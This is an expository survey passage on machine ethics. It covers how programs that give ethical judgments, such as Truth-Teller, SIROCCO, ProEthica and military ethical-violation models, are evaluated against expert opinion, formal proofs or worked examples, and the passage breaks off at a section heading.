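# Ethical judgment in machines: expert tests, formal proofs and systems that make no judgment

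## What it means for a machine to give an ethical judgment

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy that aims to create machines whose behaviour toward people is ethically acceptable. Some of its systems choose an action and carry it out, while others assess an action and leave someone else to act. *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making* (Reed, Petty and colleagues, 2015) describes a program of the second kind, for a military commander who must choose between two ethically bad options. The program calculates a weighted total of how far each option violates a list of principles, such as not harming civilians, and outputs the option with the lower total. The commander still decides, and must also consider military effectiveness and logistics, which the program does not cover.

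A machine gives an ethical judgment when it outputs a verdict on an action, such as acceptable, unacceptable, or worse than another action. Some programs instead grade the action on a scale from very ethical to very unethical. Under this definition, the machine does not have to understand its verdict. It can reach one by calculating a sum, following a chain of logical steps, or searching through old cases.

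*Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), distinguishes giving an ethical judgment from two other jobs that researchers set machines. One is representing an ethical theory in a form that a computer can process. Researchers have, for example, written out in formal logic the principle of double effect, which permits a harm as a side effect, but never as an end or a means, if the good outweighs it. The other is choosing an action and perhaps carrying it out. A household robot that scores obeying, disobeying and partly obeying a request, and then does whichever scores highest, acts as well as judges. In practice the jobs overlap, since a machine that picks the best action has usually compared the candidates first. When a program only judges, a person still decides whether to act on its judgment.

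Reed and colleagues also report a difficulty for such programs called McLaren's dilemma, after a researcher who built one for engineering ethics. A tool must either oversimplify the situation so that a computer can apply ethical principles to it, or keep the detail and give its user relevant information but no judgment. The commander's program takes the first option by reducing a military operation to a number for each principle, so its verdict can be no more reliable than those numbers.

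### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Many machines avoid harm without making ethical judgments. The usual terms for this difference come from the philosopher James Moor. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) starts with ethical impact agents, machines whose operation has good or bad consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents are machines whose designers have built ethical considerations into them, mostly to do with safety or security. Moor's examples are the cockpit alarm that warns pilots when the ground is near and the cash machine that pays out the right sum and limits daily withdrawals. The cash machine deals honestly because its programmers made it handle transactions accurately, not because it contains a rule about honesty.

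An explicit ethical agent represents ethical rules, values or cases and uses them to make decisions. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, compare it to a chess program, which represents the board and uses that representation to work out which moves are legal and which to play. Moor says such a machine acts from ethics, not merely according to it. Full ethical agents, at the top of the scale, also have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will. Ordinary human adults are the prime example. Moor thinks robot builders should aim for explicit agents, because full agency is an unrealistic goal and implicit agency is not enough. Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses the scheme's value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

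The line between implicit and explicit ethical agents is not always sharp. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) conceded that in some cases the difference may be only one of degree. A program that checks every planned move against a list of forbidden ones could be classed as either.

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, go further and reject Moor's way of drawing that distinction. Moor sorts machines by how they reason internally, but they argue that modern systems are too complex and opaque for anyone, especially a regulator, to sort them that way. They also doubt that arithmetic amounts to ethics. In their view, a machine that is given a table of outcomes with a number for each, and picks the action with the highest number, is no more a utilitarian than a pocket calculator is.

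Their own criterion has two parts, both assessed from outside the machine. Some theory of which actions are ethical must partly predict what the machine does, and must do so better than any rival theory. It must also be impossible for anyone to guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those ethical actions. Their example is a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase. The cleaner is an implicit agent if its maker can prove that it will never push the child down the stairs. It may be an explicit agent if the maker has only a good predictive theory of its behaviour, on which pushing toddlers counts as wrong.

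Oddly, under the stricter criterion used by Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, a machine proven to behave well doesn't count as explicit, however much ethical reasoning it does. They therefore list as merely implicit a flight program that ranks ethical principles when aviation rules conflict, while Tolmeijer and colleagues count the same program among those that give judgments. The stricter criterion has some merit in law, where a guarantee decides whether a failure is a product defect, but it confuses what a machine does with how much anyone can prove about it. Moor's criterion is vague in borderline cases, but it separates the two, so we can still ask whether an explicit agent's judgments have any backing.

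An explicit agent also needs an ethical theory to represent. In deontology, or rule-based ethics, an action is right if it follows the rules or duties that apply. In consequentialism, an action is right if it brings about the most well-being overall. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of a woman who helps an elderly man when teenagers harass him on the subway. A deontologist would say she did right because there is a duty to help people in distress, while a consequentialist would say she did right because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement.

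Ethical theories based on rules are hard to program because rules conflict and need exceptions, and every exception makes a rule longer. Theories based on consequences require a common measure for comparing outcomes, and the choice of measure can change the answer. About a quarter of the systems in the survey mix theories, for example by following rules until two of them conflict and only then considering consequences.

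### What can back a judgment

A machine that reasons about ethics can reason badly. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) concludes that because explicit agents are not full moral agents, the people who develop or deploy them must make sure the agents' reasoning is ethical, and so need a way to check it. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that researchers offered a test, a proof, a few worked examples, or no check at all.

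A test compares the machine's output with a ground truth, the set of answers against which the testers score it. For a program that labels photographs this is easy, because either there is a giraffe in the picture or there isn't. Whether objective moral facts exist is controversial, and even philosophers who believe in them admit that they are harder to establish than the presence of a giraffe. So testers borrow their answers from somewhere:

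- The public is one source. But opinion differs between cultures, and a single country may split down the middle over abortion or euthanasia. Agreement is no guarantee either, given how widely people once accepted slavery.
- Experts are another, and a comparison with people chosen for their expertise is an expert test. Experts in ethics disagree about fundamentals too, and some critics question whether there is such a thing as moral expertise.
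- The law gives firmer answers where it applies, as in war. It does not cover most of everyday morality. Lying is usually legal, and nobody would want a household robot that lied all day.

Tolmeijer and colleagues warn against giving this too much weight. Dilemmas like the runaway trolley are rare, and experts and the public largely agree about what decent behaviour is on many ordinary tasks, so a test restricted to those tasks can be quite informative.

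Moor suggests that, because people disagree about verdicts, a more credible test would be to ask the machine for its justifications and see whether they are as persuasive as a good human decision-maker's. This test only works for machines that can give reasons, and nearly 35% of the machines in the survey explained their output. Moor adds that a machine's competence does not settle whether to use it. A woman might prefer to choose her next meal herself, even if a robot were perfectly able to choose it for her.

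A formal proof shows that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. In model checking, software searches every possible run of a modelled system for a violation. In theorem proving, a person or a program uses logical rules to derive the required property from a description of the system. Neither method uses a panel of judges, and a successful proof covers every case the model allows, not only those somebody thought to include in a test.

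Worked examples are much weaker. Researchers run their system on a scenario or two and report the results, sometimes commenting only that they look reasonable. This gives a first idea of how the system behaves, which may be enough for a paper that is mainly about theory, but it doesn't show what the system would do in any other situation.

Engineers distinguish verification, which means showing that a system meets its specification, from validation, which means showing that the specified system is the one people need. A proof can settle only the first. Suppose the owner of an apartment building orders a stairwell light that stays on for thirty seconds after someone presses the switch. An electrician verifies the light by timing it and getting thirty seconds. But a tenant with a bad knee needs a minute and a half to climb to the fourth floor, so the light fails validation even though it works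 exactly as ordered.

Ethical programs can fail in the same two ways. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, write ethical rules in fuzzy logic, which lets a statement be partly true, and translate them into a kind of graph that software can search for structural faults. The search finds missing rules, where another rule depends on a fact that nothing supplies, and contradictions, where the same facts lead to both a conclusion and its opposite. It also finds circular rules and rules that repeat each other. A set of rules can pass all these checks and still include a wrong one, such as a rule that tells a nurse to ignore every patient over eighty.

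*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) includes a check of the rules themselves. The researchers drew up rules for a care robot, then interviewed academic experts about whether the rules were understandable, complete, correct and in line with the ethical concerns that might arise. The value of this validation depends on whom the researchers asked, because academics may know a lot about care ethics and still miss what a nursing home resident would object to.

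A proof is verification, and Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that it assumes a correct and widely accepted specification already exists. Zhong and colleagues add that a program whose reasoning passes model checking can still go wrong in the lower-level parts that control the machine's movements. An expert test is closer to validation, provided the experts' answers are the ones the machine's users need.

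### How many systems have any backing

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up related work, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines. About 15% of the papers focused on machines that make a judgment and leave a human to act. Over half of the papers had only an informal evaluation or none, and the rest were split about equally between tests and proofs.

Judgment programs do better than that average. The survey classifies eight systems as judgment programs, two of which also select actions. Four were tested against experts, three had a proof, and one had neither. The sample is small, but it suggests that verdicts are easier to check than most of what the field produces, perhaps because they can be compared with a person's answers.

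Five years later, Zhong and colleagues found that nearly 50% of the papers they examined on top-down systems, whose designers write the ethical rules or theory into the program, still lacked any form of evaluation. Most papers on bottom-up systems, which learn from examples, included one. They suspect that many top-down proposals never become finished programs that anyone could run and test. A system that learns from human answers already comes with answers to score it against.

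The two figures do not measure a trend. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify worked examples separately, then add them to the papers with no evaluation. Zhong and colleagues do not count walking a reader through a scenario as evaluation. The later survey also aimed for a representative rather than complete selection.

In the 2020 survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues used "none" where they could discern no evaluation in the paper. When an author had several papers on similar systems, they usually read only one, so they could have missed a test published elsewhere. They did send their classifications to 45 of the systems' authors, and the 18 replies led to changes in four papers' entries.

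A machine labelled "none" still makes ethical judgments, because the survey admitted only systems that are explicitly sensitive to ethical considerations, which excluded cash machines and cockpit alarms. The one judgment program with this label is a software library built to work out whether actions are permissible. It gives verdicts, but its paper offers no evidence that they are good. A cash machine gives no ethical verdicts to check, though its maker can still test thoroughly whether it counts banknotes correctly.

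## Engineering ethics: programs compared with expert decisions

An engineer with an ethical problem can look up how the profession judged earlier ones. In the United States, the Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has issued more than 650 opinions on such problems since NSPE created it in 1954. Developers of ethics programs can use these opinions both as material for a program to reason from and as ground truth for scoring it.

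Programs that draw on such records use case-based reasoning, finding decided cases similar to a new one and comparing the details, much as lawyers argue from precedent. The method suits ethics because, as *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) explains, ethical principles are too abstract for a program to apply easily by formal deduction. An engineer cannot tell from a rule such as "avoid deceptive acts" whether leaving one caveat out of a report would deceive anyone, but might be able to tell from an earlier opinion about a missing caveat.

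Bruce McLaren, after whom McLaren's dilemma is named, built two early programs of this kind. Truth-Teller compares everyday dilemmas about honesty, and SIROCCO searches the engineering board's opinions.

### Truth-Teller

Truth-Teller takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and writes a short essay comparing them. McLaren and Ashley (1995) illustrate this with two cases in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*. Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, a little league coach, discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore it.

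Someone has to enter each of these stories as a network, because the program cannot read them. The network records who might tell the truth, who would hear it, who else it would affect, and how these people are related. The program has about 80 kinds of relationship, such as attorney and client, and groups them into broader types, such as relationships of high trust. The network also lists the possible actions and the reasons for each.

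Each reason falls under one of four general reasons in a hierarchy: fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Labels show how critical its consequences are, whether it is altruistic, and whether an ethical principle supports it. Selfish reasons are included too, such as Victor's reasons for keeping quiet, which are money and professional standing.

The program first aligns the two cases by pairing reasons that match. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and Terry owes it to the other teams to enforce the rules of the game. Both reasons come under fairness in the hierarchy, so the program links them. Terry also has a reason to set the children an example of honesty. Nothing in Victor's case matches it, so the program marks it as a difference.

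It then compares how strong the reasons are. One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it rates higher on at least one of four other qualities (trust, duty, altruism and the backing of a principle) and lower on none. The program rates Victor's fairness reason as stronger than Terry's because a lawyer and client have a relationship of greater trust and duty than a coach and the opposing players, and the two reasons are equal on everything else.

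This rule leaves many pairs of reasons unranked. If two reasons are equally critical, and one involves more trust while the other is more altruistic, neither is stronger. The military commander's program described earlier adds up weighted violations, but Truth-Teller has no way to weigh trust against altruism.

In the third phase, the program selects what to present. It sorts the pair of cases into one of five types, based on whether they share reasons on both sides, one side or neither, and whether their consequences are similarly critical. Victor and Terry share general reasons both for speaking up and for keeping quiet, so the program treats their dilemmas as similar and presents their similarities first. In the last phase, it turns the selected points into English.

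The finished essay first argues that Victor has the stronger case for telling the truth because his client relies on him. It then argues that Terry may have the stronger case because he would be setting an example for children and his team probably gains little from his silence. Terry's reasons for honesty are also all principled and altruistic, whereas Victor partly wants to earn the client's goodwill. The essay doesn't say what either man should do.

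The program writes a different kind of essay when it compares Victor's case with Josh's. Josh meets a man he recognizes from the newspaper as a murderer on the run who has killed two of his three ex-wives. The man asks where the third, who is Josh's neighbor, lives. The essay opens with the danger to her life, describes the two dilemmas as difficult to compare, and does not argue whether Victor or Josh has the better reason to tell the truth.

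McLaren and Ashley gave five professional ethicists 20 of the program's essays, on randomly selected pairs of cases, and mixed in two comparisons written by people, one by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor. The ethicists knew that some texts were human and some were computer-generated, but not which were which. They graded each text from 1 to 10 on three qualities, as they would grade undergraduates' short answers, and were told to ignore clumsy wording unless it badly affected the substance. In a second test, they graded a set of five more essays that each compared Victor's case with another case.

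| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller, all involving Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The two human texts scored very differently. One scored 9, 8.8 and 8.8, the best in the set, so, given the averages, the other must have scored about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8. Two of the program's essays scored higher than that second text on all three qualities. McLaren and Ashley concluded that Truth-Teller's comparisons were mostly reasonable, though not as good as people's.

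That seems fair, but two human texts are too few to say how large the difference is. The people also compared different pairs of cases than the program did, and some pairs may be easier to write about. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge both problems and say that a stricter design would have been premature, since they mainly wanted criticism to help them improve the program. The second test's format may partly explain its higher grades. McLaren and Ashley suggest that the ethicists could see more easily what the program was doing once it had compared the same case with five others.

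One of the five graders, the medical ethicist Carson Strong, also had a connection to the method. McLaren and Ashley cite his five-step procedure, whose last step is to identify the clear-cut case that a new problem most resembles. Truth-Teller makes the kind of comparison this step needs. A panel chosen from critics of case-based ethics might have graded differently, though this doesn't make Strong's grades wrong.

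The ethicists' comments were perhaps more useful than their grades. Several complained that the program never generated "what if" questions, such as whether a different fact might change the verdict. They also questioned some of its looser matches. One objected to linking professional status with financial gain merely because both produce a benefit.

### SIROCCO and the Board's opinions

Experts can grade a program's essays for how reasonable they are. Another test is whether the program can predict the answers that experts have already given in a set of decided cases. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) used the engineering board's opinions for this second kind of test.

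The society's president appoints the Board's seven members, who are licensed engineers. According to NSPE, they consider anonymous dilemmas sent in by engineers, public officials and members of the public. They apply the society's code of ethics, earlier opinions and their own practical experience, then publish an opinion with the facts, questions, relevant code provisions, discussion and conclusions.

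McLaren thought the Board's opinions gradually give the code its meaning. An intensional definition states the conditions that something must meet to fall under a term. Writing one for a principle such as competence that a program could apply to any set of facts is difficult, perhaps impossible. An extensional definition gives instances instead. When the Board explains a decision, it links a provision of the code to particular facts, and over many opinions these links form an extensional definition. McLaren hypothesized that the links, together with the past cases the Board cites, would help predict which provisions and cases matter to a new problem.

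NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (the Board's Case 24-2) gives an example of such ties. Engineer A is an experienced environmental engineer with strong technical skills but less confidence in writing. A client wants a report on a groundwater contaminant, along with designs for changes to a site's infrastructure. Engineer A's mentor, who used to review the drafts, has just retired, so Engineer A turns to unfamiliar AI software that is new to the market. Engineer A checks the AI-written report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gives the AI-generated designs only a cursory review. The client then finds that the designs have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

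One provision of the code forbids engineers to sign documents that others prepared outside their direction and control. The Board applied it to both the report and the designs. The report stayed under Engineer A's direction and control because Engineer A reviewed it thoroughly. The designs did not get adequate oversight, and Engineer A failed to maintain responsible charge, which means active involvement in the work from start to finish. Nobody could have derived this distinction from the words "direction and control" alone, but engineers who read the opinion will know roughly how much checking of AI output the Board expects.

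SIROCCO was about two decades too early for Case 24-2, but the case can show how the program works. A person first has to encode the story in a restricted language, as a sequence of standard facts. For the designs, the sequence would run roughly like this:

1. The client hires Engineer A to design changes to the site.
2. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's work retires.
3. Engineer A enters the client's information into an unfamiliar AI tool.
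4. The tool generates plans and specifications.
5. Engineer A reviews them briefly, seals them and sends them to the client.
6. The client finds errors and missing safety features.

The program then searches its encoded cases in two stages. The first quickly shortlists cases that share many kinds of fact with the new one. The second is slower and compares who did what to whom, and in what order, in the shortlisted cases and the new one. If the new case involves an engineer who concealed a defect from a client, the first stage might shortlist a case in which a client concealed a defect from an engineer, because both contain the same kinds of people and facts. The second stage should distinguish them.

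Two old opinions would be especially useful to find for Engineer A's case. In Case 90-6 the Board decided that engineers could ethically sign and seal documents made with computer-aided drafting and design software. In Case 98-3 it found it unethical for an engineer with no experience in the field to offer design services after buying a CD-ROM advertised as making the design of any construction project as easy as clicking a mouse. Engineer A's case falls between the two, because Engineer A had expertise in the field but did not check the software's output enough.

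SIROCCO lists code provisions and past cases that seem relevant, and a tester scores the list by comparing it with the Board's own citations. In Case 24-2, for example, the Board listed nine provisions and discussed three earlier cases. If a program suggested ten provisions and six were among the Board's nine, it would have found two-thirds of the right answers, and its other four suggestions would count as mistakes.

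McLaren compared SIROCCO with two other programs. The first was a version of SIROCCO without the information that ties provisions to facts. This comparison was an ablation experiment, which removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. The second program searched the full text of the opinions and had no such information. SIROCCO did better than both, which supports McLaren's hypothesis that the Board's explanations contain information about new cases.

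### What the people who encode the cases contribute

The two comparisons do not carry equal weight, because people encoded SIROCCO's cases by hand. Someone who reduces several pages of prose to a few standard facts has to decide what matters, which is already part of the ethical analysis. In Case 24-2, an encoder might write that Engineer A "reviewed" the designs or "reviewed them briefly", and the Board's criticism depends on that difference. An encoder who has read the conclusions will tend to keep the details that mattered to the Board, even while trying to be neutral.

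The full-text program had no help from human encoders, so their work may explain some of SIROCCO's lead over it. The ablation experiment is better evidence, since both versions of SIROCCO used the same encoded facts and differed only in the links to the code of ethics. People had to encode those links too, but the Board had at least written them down.

McLaren knew encoding was a weak point. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (1999) describes a web tool meant to help different people encode cases consistently, and a test of how sensitive the program was to small changes in a case's description. If two careful people encoded the same case differently and got different lists of precedents, an engineer using the program could not tell which list to trust.

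Even a perfect encoder would start from facts that the Board wrote up after deliberating. The description of Case 24-2 already calls the review of the designs "cursory". An engineer describing the same review to a program would more likely write "I looked over the plans and adjusted them to the site", and might not mention the AI tool. A high score on published cases therefore overstates how well a program would do on problems as users describe them.

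### Why SIROCCO gives no verdict

SIROCCO takes the second option in McLaren's dilemma, giving the user relevant material and leaving the judgment to a person. Its purpose was to help engineers and students analyze new cases, and McLaren's account of principles explains why it doesn't decide them. If the meaning of "direction and control" comes from an open-ended series of examples, applying it to a new case means deciding which examples matter most, and SIROCCO has no rule for that.

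Case 24-2 also shows how much a verdict would leave out. The Board answered three questions, none of them with a plain yes or no:

- Using AI to write the report was partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A checked the text properly, but disclosed the client's private information without permission and left out required technical citations.
- Using AI for the designs was not unethical in itself, but failing to keep responsible charge was.
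- Engineer A had no obligation to tell the client about the AI, unless the contract required it, though ethical principles favor being open when AI plays a large part.

A program that labeled Engineer A's conduct "unethical" would match part of this and miss most of what an engineer could learn from it.

A program that offers material without a verdict can still influence an engineer's judgment through the cases it shows. An engineer who saw only the CD-ROM case would probably judge Engineer A more harshly than one who saw only the case in which computer-aided design was approved. But the engineer can read either opinion and check whether the comparison holds, which isn't possible with only a number or a one-word answer.

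### The Board as ground truth

The Board's decisions are a better ground truth than most programs in machine ethics have, because its members share a written code, explain their decisions at length, and have decades of precedent to keep them consistent. For a program that serves engineers, the profession's judgment is also close to what users need, since it shows them how their peers would view their conduct, although it can't establish whether the code is right.

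The Board's members do not always agree, and some opinions include dissents. On its *Board of Ethical Review Cases* page, NSPE warns that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid because the code, the law and regulations have changed. A program that retrieves a 1965 opinion may therefore report the Board's view at the time accurately but still give an engineer bad advice today.

The citations are also an incomplete answer key. The Board discusses a handful of precedents out of hundreds, and it might have found others just as useful. A program that retrieves one of those others loses marks. This makes the test too strict, while the hand-encoding makes it too lenient, and the two errors may not cancel out.

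The reasoning is sometimes questionable too. In Case 24-2 the Board said that putting the client's information into open-source AI software amounted to placing it in the public domain. But "open-source" means that anyone can inspect and reuse the software's code, not that users' data becomes public. A copy running on Engineer A's own computer need not send the data anywhere. Whether the client's information was exposed depends on where the software ran and who kept the data, and the opinion's facts don't make this clear.

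The opinion is inconsistent on disclosure. According to its discussion, AI shaped the report and designs so much that the code's rule on giving credit warranted disclosure, but according to its conclusion, Engineer A had no ethical obligation to disclose. Whether a program's answer to this question counts as correct could therefore depend on which passage is used to score it.

### ProEthica

Encoding hundreds of opinions by hand is slow, but language models can now do much of the work. In *ProEthica*, Rauch and Weber (2026) use them in a system built to help professional ethics committees compare new cases with their codes and precedents, and to determine whether professionals acted ethically. They follow McLaren in defining principles through the Board's examples.

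ProEthica breaks a case down into nine kinds of component. Roles, such as engineer and client, give rise to principles, and principles to specific obligations. States describe the situation, and resources include the knowledge available to the people in it, such as provisions of the code of ethics. Events prompt actions. Capabilities and constraints are what the people involved can and cannot do. The system uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines each kind of component and its relations to the others, to keep the output consistent. The language model must fit what it extracts to these definitions, and a user reviews the results.

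Rauch and Weber demonstrate the system on Case 24-2. The language model goes through the case three times:

| Pass | Components extracted |
|---|---|
| Context | 4 roles, 16 states, 29 resources |
| Norms | 18 principles, 18 obligations, 18 constraints, 20 capabilities |
| Time | 3 events, 7 actions |

The third pass also finds 6 causal chains and 12 relations in time, such as a request that comes before a decision. The user makes few changes, editing five definitions, approving three new classes of component and adjusting one causal chain.

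Next, the system identifies two tensions between principles, which it labels as efficiency against competence, and two conflicts between obligations, which it labels as timely delivery against validation. It also lists alternatives that Engineer A did not pursue, such as hiring a specialist or declining the project. Finally, it builds an interactive version of the case with a timeline, the decision points, links to the code and a comparison with 23 similar precedents, while the Board discussed only three.

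This is far more detail than SIROCCO's list of facts, but some of it conflicts with the case. The system classifies Case 24-2 as a violation of a competence boundary, and one of its causal chains runs from lacking competence to violating an obligation. But the Board wrote that Engineer A "is not incompetent", contrasted the case with that of the CD-ROM buyer, and blamed Engineer A for failing to oversee the work properly. The system also extracted the item "Client requests AI design", but in the Board's account the client asked for a report and designs, and using AI was Engineer A's own idea.

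Engineer A had never used the AI tool before, and on a charitable reading of the first error, the system's label "Engineer lacks AI competence" may mean only that. But the distinction matters in practice, because an engineer who lacks competence should decline the work or bring in someone qualified, which are the alternatives ProEthica lists, while a competent but careless engineer should check the drawings.

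Both errors got past the ontology and the human reviewer. An ontology can ensure that "lacks competence" has the right form for a state, but not that it is true of this engineer. Dyoub and Lisi's structural checks have the same limit. The language model made these mistakes even though its input included the Board's discussion and conclusions, which gave the correct answer. A person who encodes cases by hand can misread them too, but a committee that receives 133 neatly labeled components may be less inclined to read the original.

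The demonstration gives no accuracy figure. An earlier description of the project, *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025), mentions encouraging initial tests, also without figures, and presents the system as an aid to human judgment rather than a replacement for it. The first figures appear in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027), which tests whether ProEthica can find the precedents that the Board cited in 119 cases.

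For this test, the system turns each extracted component into an embedding, a list of numbers used to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning. Because each component has its own embedding, a user can see whether two cases resemble each other in their principles, roles or actions. The methods that used this structure recovered the cited precedents at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection and did better than embeddings of whole sections of the opinions.

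If a program returns 10 of the other 118 cases, chance would recover about 8% of the cited precedents. Three times chance would be about a quarter of them, and eight times would be about two-thirds. A committee could use a search that finds two-thirds of the precedents, but if the search found only a quarter, the committee would still have to do most of the searching itself.

The comparison with whole-section embeddings is more informative than the one with chance, because it suggests that breaking cases into components helps. It is also fairer than SIROCCO's comparison with full-text search, because a language model did most of the extraction for ProEthica. The result could still overstate the system's performance for two reasons. The Board's discussions name the precedents and explain why they matter, so components taken from those passages would contain hints that a new case lacks. The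 opinions are also public, so the language model may have seen them in training.

*A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) adds a second study, in which people with engineering training assessed the five views of a case that ProEthica produces and judged each view helpful for analyzing cases. This finding is relevant to a tool meant for committees, but people can find an analysis helpful without noticing that it has misread the case. To test ProEthica's judgments, someone would have to give it only the facts of cases that the Board decided after the language model's training ended and compare its conclusions with the Board's.

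## Military choices: a model fitted to a survey of experts

Researchers at the University of Alabama in Huntsville set out to build a program that compares military actions ethically, but they found no accepted body of precedent to test it against, like the engineering board's opinions for engineers. They created their own ground truth by asking soldiers and academics to compare pairs of actions, then adjusted a formula until its answers matched the respondents' as closely as possible. They did this twice. The first formula adds up harms, and the second, which the commander's program described earlier uses, adds up violations of principles.

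### The metric of evil

The US Army funded the first formula, the metric of evil, to help commanders find the lesser of two evils. Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, explain how it works. The user estimates 27 kinds of harm for each action, such as civilians killed, soldiers captured, cultural sites destroyed and treaties violated, and states whether each harm is intentional or merely foreseen. The program then calculates the evil of each action:

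E = Σ (nᵢ^D × mᵢ^F × wᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the amount of harm i, mᵢ measures how intentional it is, and wᵢ is the weight of that kind of harm. The exponent F controls how much intention matters, and the exponent D controls how much each additional harm adds. If D is 0.5, killing 100 people counts as only ten times as evil as killing one.

To set the weights and exponents, the team gave historical case studies to 35 people, 20 from the Army and 15 who were clergy or professors. The participants compared, for example, the actions of the United States with those of the Taliban. The best-fitting version put 90% of the weight on civilians killed, 7% on civilians captured or missing, and 3% on enemy soldiers captured or missing. The other 24 kinds of harm, including wounded civilians, got no weight.

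The formula gives weight to capturing a civilian but none to maiming one, a position nobody would defend. The most likely explanation is that the team had to set 27 weights using only four case studies, and Reed and Jones say that the data cannot support strong generalizations. When the team later refitted the formula to new scenarios and a new group of experts, civilian casualties fell to 51% of the total weight, and the destruction of a country's own utilities rose from zero to about 40%. Because the weights changed so much, they probably reflect the choice of cases more than anyone's settled values.

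One participant in the first study also asked how many casualties the defense of democracy, communism or a warlord's power could justify. The team replaced the formula partly because it could not account for such a question.

### Four principles and a weighted sum

The replacement is the relative ethical violation model. Reed and colleagues took candidate principles from four sources: the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties, a standard set of principles for medical ethics, the US law of armed conflict, and just war theory as the Catholic Catechism presents it. They counted the last two double because these deal with war, and kept the four principles that scored at least 4 points out of 6:

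- Civilian non-maleficence: avoid harming civilians, especially on purpose.
- Necessity: use force only when it is militarily necessary and peaceful means have failed.
- Proportionality: do not cause damage far greater than the aggressor caused.
- Prospect of success: do not inflict harm for a lost cause.

To compare actions A and B, the model takes the extent to which B violates each principle, subtracts the extent to which A does, multiplies the difference by the principle's weight, and adds up the results:

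ΔV = Σ (vBⱼ − vAⱼ) × wⱼ

The fitted weights are 1.00 for civilian non-maleficence, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0.00 for prospect of success.

One of the test scenarios concerns a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Green and Purple. Purple's troops have seized a village in a Green-controlled province and will not let the residents leave. Green can retake the village with a ground assault, which would cause about 700 civilian and 65 combatant casualties and destroy two cultural sites. Or it can bomb the occupiers' supply base across the border. Purple has evacuated civilians from the area, so the strike would cause no civilian casualties, but it would cause about 5,000 combatant casualties, as many as both sides have suffered in three years of fighting. Purple would also probably see it as a dangerous escalation.

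Reed and colleagues label the ground assault (A) a violation of civilian non-maleficence and the air strike (B) a violation of proportionality. If each violation counts as 1, the calculation is:

ΔV = (0 − 1) × 1.00 + (1 − 0) × 0.25 = −0.75

The ground assault's violations total 1.00 and the air strike's total 0.25, so the model should choose the air strike. But the published rule chooses action A, here the ground assault, when ΔV is below zero. ΔV is negative whenever A has the larger total, so the rule as printed always chooses the worse action.

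This is almost certainly a misprint, because the model's purpose and the discussion of its weights both depend on the model choosing the smaller violation. The published scores can't prove that the rule was misprinted, since software that followed the printed rule would have matched the experts equally well with the weights in reverse order. But the fitted weights fall in exactly the order of importance that Reed and colleagues had conjectured, which would be an odd coincidence if the software had followed the printed rule.

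The calculation leaves out the 700 civilians. The formula can represent degrees of violation, but each scenario only labels the principle that each action violates, so the result would be the same with seven civilian casualties or 7,000. The calculation also leaves out the risk of nuclear war, although an expert who worried about it could reasonably conclude that the air strike is the greater danger to civilians.

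### The survey

Four principles make six pairs, and Reed and colleagues wrote one scenario for each pair, based on real events.

| Historical basis | First action and the principle it violates | Second action and the principle it violates |
|---|---|---|
| US submarine campaign against Japan, 1945 | End a blockade: civilian non-maleficence | Continue it: necessity |
| Kashmir dispute | Ground assault: civilian non-maleficence | Air strike: proportionality |
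| US operations in Afghanistan | Urban sweep: civilian non-maleficence | Rural patrols: prospect of success |
| Sinking of the *General Belgrano*, 1982 | Sink an escorting warship: necessity | Sink a transport: proportionality |
| Battle of the Bulge, 1944–1945 | Surrender unconditionally: necessity | Counter-offensive: prospect of success |
| Seizure of the *Mayaguez*, 1975 | Military rescue: proportionality | Seize a ship and negotiate: prospect of success |

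Participants did not see the labels, and some might have disagreed with them. For example, surrender is labeled a violation of necessity, although that principle restricts the use of force and surrender uses none. As with SIROCCO's encoded cases, part of the ethical analysis takes place before the program runs.

In the online survey, participants chose one of five answers for each scenario, ranging from a clear preference for one action, through no preference, to a clear preference for the other. The software shuffled the scenarios and the options, and named the countries after random colors, excluding red and blue because of their associations. Participants took an average of about 17.5 minutes to judge all six scenarios.

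The team contacted more than 1,000 people directly and got 141 responses, from 51 military experts, 35 humanities experts and 55 non-experts. Participants classified themselves, and the categories were broad. Government civilians could count as military experts, and humanities experts could include social workers and anyone with an advanced degree in history or psychology. Few of these people may have studied the ethics of war.

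### What the agreement figures mean

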